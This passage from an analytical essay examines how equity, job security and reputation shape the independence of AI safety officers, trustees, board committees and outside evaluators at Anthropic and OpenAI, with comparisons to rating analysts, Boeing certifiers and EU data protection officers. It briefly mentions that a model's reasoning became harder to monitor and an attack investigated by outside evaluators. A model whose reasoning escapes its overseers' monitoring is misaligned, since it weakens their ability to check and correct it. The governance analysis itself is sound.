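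Colleagues can also support a cautious officer. According to the open letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition to slow frontier development. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies are scared their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. A safety officer whom the researchers respect could benefit from that fear, because some researchers might quit if the company overruled or fired the officer.

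### A name for good judgement

An officer who clears a model that then causes a disaster will probably never hold such a post again. An officer who stops a harmless model is rarely proved wrong, because nobody can show what the model would have done. Concern for reputation should therefore make officers more cautious, especially about severe accidents, where equity is least effective at encouraging caution.

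But most borderline models would have done no great harm, even if the officer was right to stop them. Suppose an officer halts ten models, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them would have caused one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If rivals then release similar models without trouble, colleagues will remember the officer's decisions as ten false alarms.

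An officer who clears a model that causes harm can point out that the evaluators, the chief executive and the outside reviewers missed the danger too, but one who wrongly halts a model against everyone else's advice has nobody to share the blame with. In an ambiguous case, agreeing with the majority is therefore also usually safer for the officer's reputation.

The incentive to be accurate is also weak when outsiders don't know who made the decision. Whoever judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, for example, staked no public reputation on it. A company could strengthen the incentive by publishing each decision with the officer's name, reasons and estimated chance of serious harm, so that specialists could compare the estimates with later evidence. Publication would also expose the officer to public anger over unpopular decisions, which could push them toward more or less caution.

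### Credit-rating analysts and their next jobs

Credit-rating analysts provide some of the best evidence on how the hope of a future job affects judgement. US rules bar them from rating a company whose securities they own, so an analyst who hopes to work for a company they rate is in much the same position as a safety officer without equity.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to those from other agencies, which should also have raised their ratings if the companies' finances had improved. The analysts did not inflate their ratings of other companies.

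Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that analysts who went on to join investment banks had rated securities more accurately than other analysts who rated similar securities at the same time. Banks want to hire people who are good at judging risk, so an analyst who hopes to join one has a reason to get the ratings right. Some of the difference may also be because the banks picked analysts who were already better.

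These results are compatible, because an analyst can rate hundreds of securities carefully to build a good reputation and still rate too generously the one company that is about to offer a job. An AI safety officer has fewer chances to build a record of accuracy, since there are few frontier models and the right answer often never becomes clear. Every decision also concerns the officer's current employer, which may well be the next one too. A member of OpenAI's advisory group who expects to return to a research team after a year is closer to the position of the analysts who inflated ratings.

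Since 2010, US law has required a rating agency to review an analyst's recent work when the analyst leaves for a company they helped to rate. If a conflict of interest influenced a rating, the agency must revise it where appropriate. When its safety officer takes another job, an AI company could similarly ask outsiders to re-examine the models the officer cleared in the previous year. The review would come too late to undo a release, but the company could still strengthen the safeguards on a model it was selling. An officer who expected the review would also have less reason to do a future manager a favour.

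### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Some Boeing employees are in a position closer to a safety officer's. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows these employees, called unit members, to certify on its behalf that parts of the company's aircraft meet safety rules, but Boeing pays them. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress made it unlawful for supervisors at large aircraft manufacturers to interfere with unit members' work, and ordered an expert review.

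The expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that the new structure still allowed retaliation, particularly through salary and furlough ranking (the order in which the company sends staff home without pay when work is short), and that this affected unit members' ability to do their delegated work.

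The finding concerns opportunities for retaliation, not how often managers took them. It is still a warning for AI companies, because Boeing's certifiers had a regulator and a federal statute behind them, and an AI safety officer would usually have neither. A manager can also retaliate without firing anyone. A slightly smaller raise or a slightly worse place in the furlough ranking for a difficult engineer is hard for an outsider to detect and harder to prove.

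An AI company can apply similar pressure by limiting the computing power that safety teams need to run their tests. Transformer reported that Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in 2024 and complained that the team was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of its total computing power. A safety officer with a guaranteed salary could still have too little computing power to find out whether a model was dangerous.

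### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. None of them is known to have belonged to the Safety Advisory Group, but they produced the kind of evidence and argument that such a group relies on. Korbak had helped investigate why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

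The three told their story in Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety bodies, and in posts on X. Each had received a different explanation:

- Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, gave him no details and put nothing in writing. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced, he added that "talking to METR was my job".
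- Balesni said that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. He had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to the letter, and had kept his managers informed.
- Wang said that the company fired her for opening an executive's email. She had once had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove her access, and reported the mistake within minutes.

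According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak believed that OpenAI had really fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni wrote that the three researchers had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had violated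 policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

The Wall Street Journal later traced the dismissals to a search for a leak, in an article that ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research non-profit. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their messages with him on the app Signal. Some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

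Greenblatt has denied leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers say they were not the source and don't know who was. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so the public has no clear explanation for her dismissal. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that the company has since referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

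OpenAI could have had a good reason. A company is entitled to investigate a leak about its designs, and it may keep personnel matters private to protect the people involved. OpenAI had also tolerated blunt public criticism from at least one of the three, Korbak, who had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he could say so. But OpenAI's vague account is hard to test, and the company has faced a similar dispute before. It fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account, quoted in *openai 8 the right to warn*, the company told him that he would have received only a warning if he hadn't also written a memo about its security.

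Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say which account of the 2026 dismissals is right, but either could make other employees more cautious. If the company fired the three over careless handling of secrets, staff still don't know exactly what the mistake was, so they may avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, and few current staff would contradict the company in public. thezvi argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI could repair the damage only by spending effort or money to show that dissent won't harm a career. He suggests clear rules on working with outsiders as an early test.

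In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, so it did not cut METR off, which the three researchers had feared it would do. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the researchers saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access. That month California also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the court may never have to decide why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

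Because OpenAI no longer threatens to cancel the vested equity of staff who leave, the three former employees could criticise the company without risking theirs. They still lost their jobs and any unvested equity. An officer who had never owned a share could lose their job in the same way.

### Protecting the officer's job

A company could protect its safety officer from dismissal in several ways, each of which covers only some of the officer's career stakes.

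| Protection | What it removes | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One long fixed term with guaranteed pay | Worry about renewal, and most of the financial cost of dismissal | The next job, colleagues and reputation |
| Dismissal only by the board | The chief executive's power to fire the officer alone | Pay and promotion, unless the board controls those too |
| A legal shield like the EU data protection officer's | Dismissal or penalties for doing the job | Disputes over the real reason, and jobs elsewhere |
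| California's 2025 frontier AI law | Retaliation for reporting a serious danger to managers or government | Penalties for caution that falls short of such a report |

**Fixed terms.** If an officer has a renewable one-year term, the company can get rid of a difficult officer by letting the term expire. A single five-year term without renewal prevents this, and the company could promise to pay the rest of the salary if it ended the contract early. It would presumably want an exception for serious misconduct, and the OpenAI dispute shows how much could depend on what counts as misconduct. The contract should therefore require an independent arbitrator to find misconduct before the payments stop.

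Towards the end of the term, the officer will start thinking about the next job. The company could pay another year's salary, $2.5 million in the example, on condition that the officer did not work for it or any other AI developer during that year. This would make it harder to trade a lenient decision for a job.

Under Article 76 of the EU's bank supervision directive, a bank can't remove its head of risk management without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role. An AI company could adopt the same rule for its safety officer in its governance documents. The chief executive would then have to give reasons for a dismissal, and the officer would have a chance to explain the dispute to people who don't manage the release schedule.

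If only the board can fire the safety officer, the officer's protection depends on the board's independence. Directors may own shares, and the chief executive is usually a director. OpenAI's experience in 2023 also suggests that a board can struggle to resist management and staff when they act together. Still, a board is less likely than an annoyed manager to fire someone in a hurry.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on privacy law and monitors compliance. Article 38 bars the organisation from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing this work. The officer must report directly to the highest level of management and may not have other duties that create a conflict of interest.

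EU regulators interpret "penalise" broadly. Under their guidance, penalties include delayed promotion and the denial of benefits that other employees receive, and even threatening a penalty can break the rule. A similar rule for AI safety officers would cover much of what worried the Boeing panel, although an officer would still have to prove why they weren't promoted.

The EU rule doesn't protect an officer who is dismissed for an unrelated reason, so an employer may claim to have such a reason. Germany goes further and generally allows dismissal only for just cause. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this approach in 2022, in a case about Leistritz, a company that had dismissed its data protection officer during a reorganisation. An employer in Germany therefore needs a reason serious enough to satisfy a court, and can't simply say it has lost trust in the officer.

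Data protection officers advise, and their employers remain responsible for the decisions, so they resemble OpenAI's advisory group more than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. A company might resist giving the same job security to someone who could stop a release, because a poor decision-maker would be hard to remove.

SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

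A safety officer would almost certainly be a protected employee. If the officer showed that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. That rule would be useful in a dispute like OpenAI's, where the two sides disagree about motive.

But the law protects reports of danger, and many threshold decisions are made on weaker evidence. An officer who wants a delay because the tests are inconclusive may not have reasonable cause to believe that a specific and substantial danger exists. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports, but this is little use to an officer whose objections everyone would recognise. Outside evaluators aren't on the list of protected recipients, so the law wouldn't by itself have covered Korbak's messages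 to METR.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the law narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. These limits matter less to the safety officer than to the officer's colleagues. An engineer on a product team who notices a dangerous result may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law may still help if the engineer reports a legal violation.

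### Comparing a career with a shareholding

Whether a career stake is as strong as equity depends on how much the officer would lose by leaving, and how far a warning raises the chance of having to leave. The table compares the expected cost of one warning for four officers. The assumptions are illustrative:

- a warning raises the chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points
- a dismissed officer earns $300,000 a year elsewhere for three years, then finds a job that pays as well as the old one
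- an officer with equity holds the options on 100,000 Anthropic shares from the earlier example, where a halt would cut the share price by 10 per cent and the warning had a one in four chance of deciding the matter

| Officer | Expected loss through shares already held | Expected loss through the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earns $2.5 million a year, mostly in stock | $185,000 | $330,000 |
| Earns $2.5 million a year in cash | Nothing | $330,000 |
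| Earns $555,000 a year in cash | Nothing | $38,000 |
| Earns $2.5 million a year in cash, guaranteed for three years | Nothing | Nothing |

Replacing the stock with cash removes only about a third of the total expected loss for the officer on $2.5 million. Generous cash pay also makes the job more expensive to lose, so a company that removes the equity has a strong reason to guarantee the officer's pay. The guarantee for the officer in the table would cost the company up to $7.5 million if it dismissed the officer on the first day, and nothing extra if the officer served the full three years.

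The weakest assumption is that a warning raises the chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the petition far outnumber the three researchers the company fired, so speaking up alone probably carries a much smaller risk. Stopping a flagship model could carry a larger one, because it would directly cost the company money and everyone would know who did it. For the officer paid mostly in stock, the job matters more than the shares if a warning raises the chance of dismissal by more than about 3 percentage points.

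The comparison also leaves out friendship and reputation, which have no obvious price and can push the officer towards release or a halt. A large shareholding pushes more consistently towards release, at least when the chance of disaster is small. If the market reacts badly to a halt, the officer's shares lose value however well the managers treat the officer.

For a founder, the shares matter far more than the job. On the same assumptions about a halt, an Anthropic founder's expected loss through shares would be about $500 million, roughly 1,500 times the $330,000 in the table, or about 300 times if the founder ignores the shares pledged to charity. A company with a founder in the post should deal with the shares first, while one that hired its officer from outside should start with the employment contract.

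## Trustees, directors and outside evaluators without equity

An AI company's managers can't withhold a salary or promotion from someone who earns a living elsewhere, so outsiders avoid most of the career worries of an in-house safety officer. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely partly on outsiders, who serve as trustees, directors or visiting evaluators. But outsiders usually see less of the company's work than its staff do, many have little power to stop a model, and some own shares.

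### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic wrote on the cover of its prospectus that its Long-Term Benefit Trust is intended to be an "independent body of financially disinterested trustees". The trust owns one share of Class T stock, which carries no right to profits but generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Under the original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of directors they could elect rose gradually.

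Anthropic listed four trustees when it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. The others are Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and has a background in global health; Richard Fontaine, who works on national security; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five, so one place was empty.

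The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service. The announcement doesn't give the amount. If the fee is fixed, a trustee loses no money when a halt lowers the share price, so the trustees are much closer to being financially disinterested than any Anthropic employee could be. If the company pays the fee, they would still fail the strictest reading of the income requirement.

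The trustees also have more job security than the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. They serve one-year terms but elect their own successors, in consultation with the company, so a trustee who wants another year has to satisfy the other trustees, not management.

Two of the four have worked with Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee married to its president. Shah was a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, and Cuéllar led the Carnegie Endowment when Karnofsky was a visiting scholar there. These connections involve no money and are common in a small field, but Anthropic takes personal ties seriously in its standard for outside reviewers. Anthropic's staff will also probably give some of their pledged equity to global health charities, so organisations in Shah's field could lose money when Anthropic's share price falls, even if he owns no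 shares.

The trustees cannot make a threshold call. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make it, and the trustees usually learn of it afterwards. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei either. To stop a model against management's wishes, the trustees would have to go through the board:

1. They learn of the decision and conclude that it was wrong.
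2. They persuade the directors they elected to intervene, or replace them with people who will.
3. Those directors outvote the rest of the board and order a halt or dismiss the chief executive.

This could work against a company that ignored its safety policy for months, but it is a slow way to stop a release that is days away. The trust does receive advance notice of certain actions, but the examples in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) are transfers of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, not ordinary releases.

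The trustees may also struggle to judge the evidence. The prospectus lists AI safety first among their intended areas of expertise, but the announcement of Bernanke's appointment describes their collective experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the original five, left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical training have to rely on summaries from Anthropic's staff, who own shares.

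Until the listing, the board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trustees, who alone could fill his seat, had not replaced him. According to loops, the trust had then elected only three of the six remaining directors, which left it without a majority, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

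### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official and former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. The trust appears to have appointed both men, and both own equity in Anthropic.

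The table uses the $83 offer price and the holdings that Financial Express took from the prospectus. It also includes the board's lead independent director and the director whom investors elected before the listing.

| Director | Role | Holding | Value | Loss from a 10% fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vas Narasimhan | Safety and risk committee | 176,050 shares and RSUs | $14.6 million | $1.5 million |
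| Chris Liddell | Safety and risk committee | 9,410 RSUs | $781,000 | $78,000 |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | 9,410 RSUs | $781,000 | $78,000 |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director, partner at the investor Spark Capital | None in her own name | None directly | Depends on her share of Spark's gains |

Liddell and his wife also expressed interest in buying up to $3 million of shares in the listing. If they bought the full amount, his loss from a 10 per cent fall would rise to about $378,000. A charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. That purchase would not affect his own wealth, but it would give him a charitable reason to care about the share price.

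The trustees have no financial interest in the company, but the directors who act for them do. This is not a conflict under Delaware's test. Paying directors in stock suits most of a board's work, such as approving budgets and takeovers, but it suits a safety committee much less because the committee mostly protects people who own no shares.

Anthropic could fix part of this by paying the committee's members in cash. Replacing Liddell's RSUs would cost less than $1 million. Narasimhan holds nearly all his shares through a company he controls, so they look more like an investment than a director's fee. He would have to sell them or leave the committee. The next time the trustees fill a seat, they could also require the new member to hold no equity.

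### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's equivalent committee has more direct power. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, Sam Altman left it and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

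OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, can stop the company from releasing a model until it addresses the committee's concerns. California and Delaware made that power a condition of letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025. Under the agreements, the committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, and Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' returns.

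Kolter is well placed for an outsider because he has formal access and technical knowledge, and his main job is at a university. His committee can also stop a release directly, and Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power. But Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The public therefore can't tell whether the committee ever uses this power or how often members consider using it.

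Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, the company in which Dan Hendrycks had invested. Gray Swan could gain from stricter safety requirements, but also from a good relationship with OpenAI, a natural customer. These opposing interests may not cancel out. A company that wanted a disinterested chair would ask him to give up his stake, or at least have someone else decide any matter involving Gray Swan.

The committee's place inside the foundation creates another difficulty. At the time of the restructuring, a 10 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would have left the foundation with $13 billion less to give away. Kolter wouldn't lose any of that himself, but under the federal conflict-of-interest statute the foundation's loss would count as his because he helps run it. A director who cares about the foundation's charitable work is in much the same position as an Anthropic employee who has given shares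 to charity.

The committee members' holdings are unknown, and they will be harder to check than holdings at Anthropic until OpenAI publishes a prospectus. The committee's powers may not be permanent. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made a listing difficult, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement.

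### The dismissal of Sam Altman

When OpenAI first took outside investment in 2019, it allowed only a minority of its directors to hold financial stakes. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the non-profit's mission.

By November 2023 the board had three members who worked for OpenAI (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders who held no equity in it (D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley). On Friday 17 November, the three outsiders and Sutskever dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

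The three outside directors had no shares to lose, but they needed the vote of at least one person whose career was at the company to have a majority. That vote came from Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist.

Altman's dismissal put in doubt a pending tender offer led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, in which staff expected to sell roughly $1 billion of equity. The offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value earlier that year.

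Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to reverse its decision. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and offered to match the pay of any OpenAI staff who followed them.

On Monday, staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who wrote that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. The tender offer later went ahead.

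Staff had a lot of money at stake, because they had no other practical way to turn their profit participation units into cash. An employee with $2 million of units at the new price would have held about $670,000 worth if the valuation had fallen back to the $29 billion of early 2023. If staff had shared the expected $1 billion equally, each would have received about $1.3 million, although the actual amounts would have varied widely.

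Several facts suggest that staff were not revolting only to protect the sale. The directors gave them almost no explanation, and staff complained about that at length in their letter. They also wrote that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". Many had joined to work with Altman and their colleagues, and would have resented losing both in one weekend. Toner said in 2024 that staff had heard only two options, Altman's return with a new board or the end of the company. Someone who believed that would have had good reason to sign even without owning equity.

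Signing also became easier as others signed. Employees told Business Insider afterwards that some colleagues had felt pressured and that few really wanted to work at Microsoft. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, so some staff may have thought their money was safe whether or not they left. Equity did not decide everyone's behaviour, as Daniel Kokotajlo appears to have been one of the few who didn't sign, despite his large holding.

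The pending sale probably made the reaction faster and closer to unanimous, and it gave investors a reason to press hard. But most of the staff would probably have backed a popular chief executive anyway when nobody would explain his dismissal. Nobody can separate the two causes in this case, because every employee with equity also had a job and colleagues to protect.

Altman's dismissal is also an imperfect guide to safety decisions. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed it, found in 2024 that it arose from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner disputes part of this, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Either way, the directors were removing a chief executive rather than stopping a model. Staff would have less reason to revolt over a two-week halt, because it would affect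 them much less than losing their chief executive.

Nobody has shown that the outside directors decided as they did for money, though some commentators pointed to D'Angelo's chatbot service, Poe, as a possible competing interest. Having no equity let the directors act against the company's financial interest, but their decision could last only if staff kept working, Microsoft kept supplying computers, and investors kept buying equity. All of them were free to stop, and most had a financial stake in the company.

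### How founders and staff can override Anthropic's trust

At OpenAI in 2023, staff had no vote on who ran the company, so they had to threaten to leave to influence the decision. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders and employees can formally overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if they act together.

The possibility that stockholders could override the trust predates the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms the company hadn't published. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later found that changing the trust by amendment required a large stockholder vote and the support of at least 75 per cent of the board, which is six directors on a board of seven. If the trust had elected four of the seven, at least three of those four would have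 to vote to weaken it. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

By October, loops could find nothing in Anthropic's certificate that let other shareholders override the trust without its consent. He presumed that the unpublished trust agreement gave a large majority some way to dissolve the trust. Outsiders had spent years trying to work out how secure the trustees were, even though the trust was meant to reassure them.

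The listing added two special classes of stock. Neither carries any right to profits.

Class F is a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A company called Founder LLC holds it on behalf of Anthropic's seven founders. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four can normally decide, although Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that some decisions need more votes. If the founders can't agree, the share generally follows the votes of other shareholders. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found that Anthropic's first confidential draft had no founder share, leaving control with the trust.

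Class E goes to employees other than the founders and carries votes on a limited set of matters. Staff receive it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so someone who has pledged 100,000 shares has about ten times the votes of someone who has pledged 10,000. A recent recruit who has pledged nothing has few votes or none. Most of these votes therefore belong to early employees who became rich and chose to give part of the money away.

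This is a better way to choose voters than counting shares, since it favours people who have given up some of their stake. But a pledge doesn't make an employee disinterested, because a fall in the share price still lowers the value of both the gift and the shares they keep. They would still work for Anthropic, and might have to vote on whether trustees could remove the people who run the company.

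The founders have a stronger financial interest than the staff, with stakes worth about $20 billion each. If the trust tried to replace directors for letting a dangerous model through, overruling it would require both founders and staff, and both groups would lose money from a long halt. The trustees' decision would stand only if enough founders or staff accepted it.

A reasonable argument for the override is that the trustees are few, choose their own successors and mostly lack technical training, so a mistaken or captured trust could do serious damage if nobody could correct it. The override is also harder to use than a staff walkout because two groups must agree. Employees can't overrule the trust alone, and founders who thought the trustees were right could refuse to help. In November 2023, a majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and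 the board's decision to fire Sam Altman was reversed within days.

The founders' share has no fixed end date. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the share for nothing and Class E ends. The trust would keep its power to elect a majority and would no longer face this override, about 18 months after the number of eligible founders fell below three. thezvi expects this to happen well after the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will become most powerful.

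### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as confirming that the company will do this even if its rivals don't.

Anthropic took in six METR staff in October, and OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other assessors in November. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each of the six evaluators, so they can't check everything. But they can choose what to look at, which a reviewer who only receives a finished report can't do.

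Evaluators like METR's have the technical knowledge that Anthropic's trustees lack, but no power to stop a release. Their influence comes mainly from publishing, which at Anthropic they can do without the company's approval. A company that expects an expert to contradict its safety report in public has a reason to write it more carefully.

Outside evaluation works best if the evaluators finish before the release. If they publish a month later, customers are already using the model, and withdrawing it would cost more than delaying it would have. A company could promise to wait a fixed number of days between giving evaluators the final version and releasing it, and to publish a reply if it went ahead over their objections.

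METR refuses AI companies' money, but it has used free model access and computing credits from them. It may depend even more on having access at all. If an evaluator embarrasses a company, the company's staff may become less helpful, or the company may not renew the agreement. An officer on a one-year term is in a similar position, and a company could reduce the problem in the same way, with a longer agreement that it can end early only for a stated reason.

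| Outsiders | Financial interest | Access | Knowledge | Power over a threshold call | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's trustees | No equity | Mostly told after the decision | Policy, law, health and economics | Can ask for an outside review, advise, and replace directors | Presumably Anthropic, for their time |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Equity worth $781,000 and $14.6 million | As directors, usually told afterwards | Running large companies | Can act through the board | Anthropic, partly in RSUs |
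| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Not public; the chair co-founded an AI security company | Can demand information | Chair is an AI researcher | Can halt a release | Members' main jobs are mostly elsewhere |
| METR staff at Anthropic | METR takes no company money | Internal systems | Specialists in testing models | Can publish, cannot halt | METR, from donations |

The trustees and the evaluators would be more useful if METR's staff reported directly to the trust as well as to management. The trustees would no longer have to rely on shareholders' summaries, and the evaluators would have an audience with power over the board. Anthropic could arrange this without changing who owns anything. If the trustees then used their existing right to ask for a full outside review, METR's staff would already know where to look.

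### Independence rules for auditors

METR set its own policy on taking money from AI companies, and another evaluator could choose a looser one. Anthropic also wrote its own standard for outside reviewers and can change it. A law could set one standard for everyone.

California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, after considering how independent each was from the AI industry. An organisation that later lost its independence could lose its approval. The independence requirement would cover more than shareholdings, because a certifier can also depend on the industry for fees, funding or future jobs for its staff.

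A general requirement that certifiers be independent leaves more to the judgment of the official applying it than the SEC's detailed rule for auditors does. An attorney general's office would have to decide whether a certifier could employ someone with $50,000 of vested Anthropic stock, or accept a grant from a fund that OpenAI staff contribute to.

If developers chose and paid their certifiers, a strict certifier could also lose business to a lenient one, as in Gujarat. A ban on owning shares would not prevent this. The attorney general could assign certifiers and pay them from a common fund, but so few organisations can test a frontier model that the same two or three would keep returning to the same companies.
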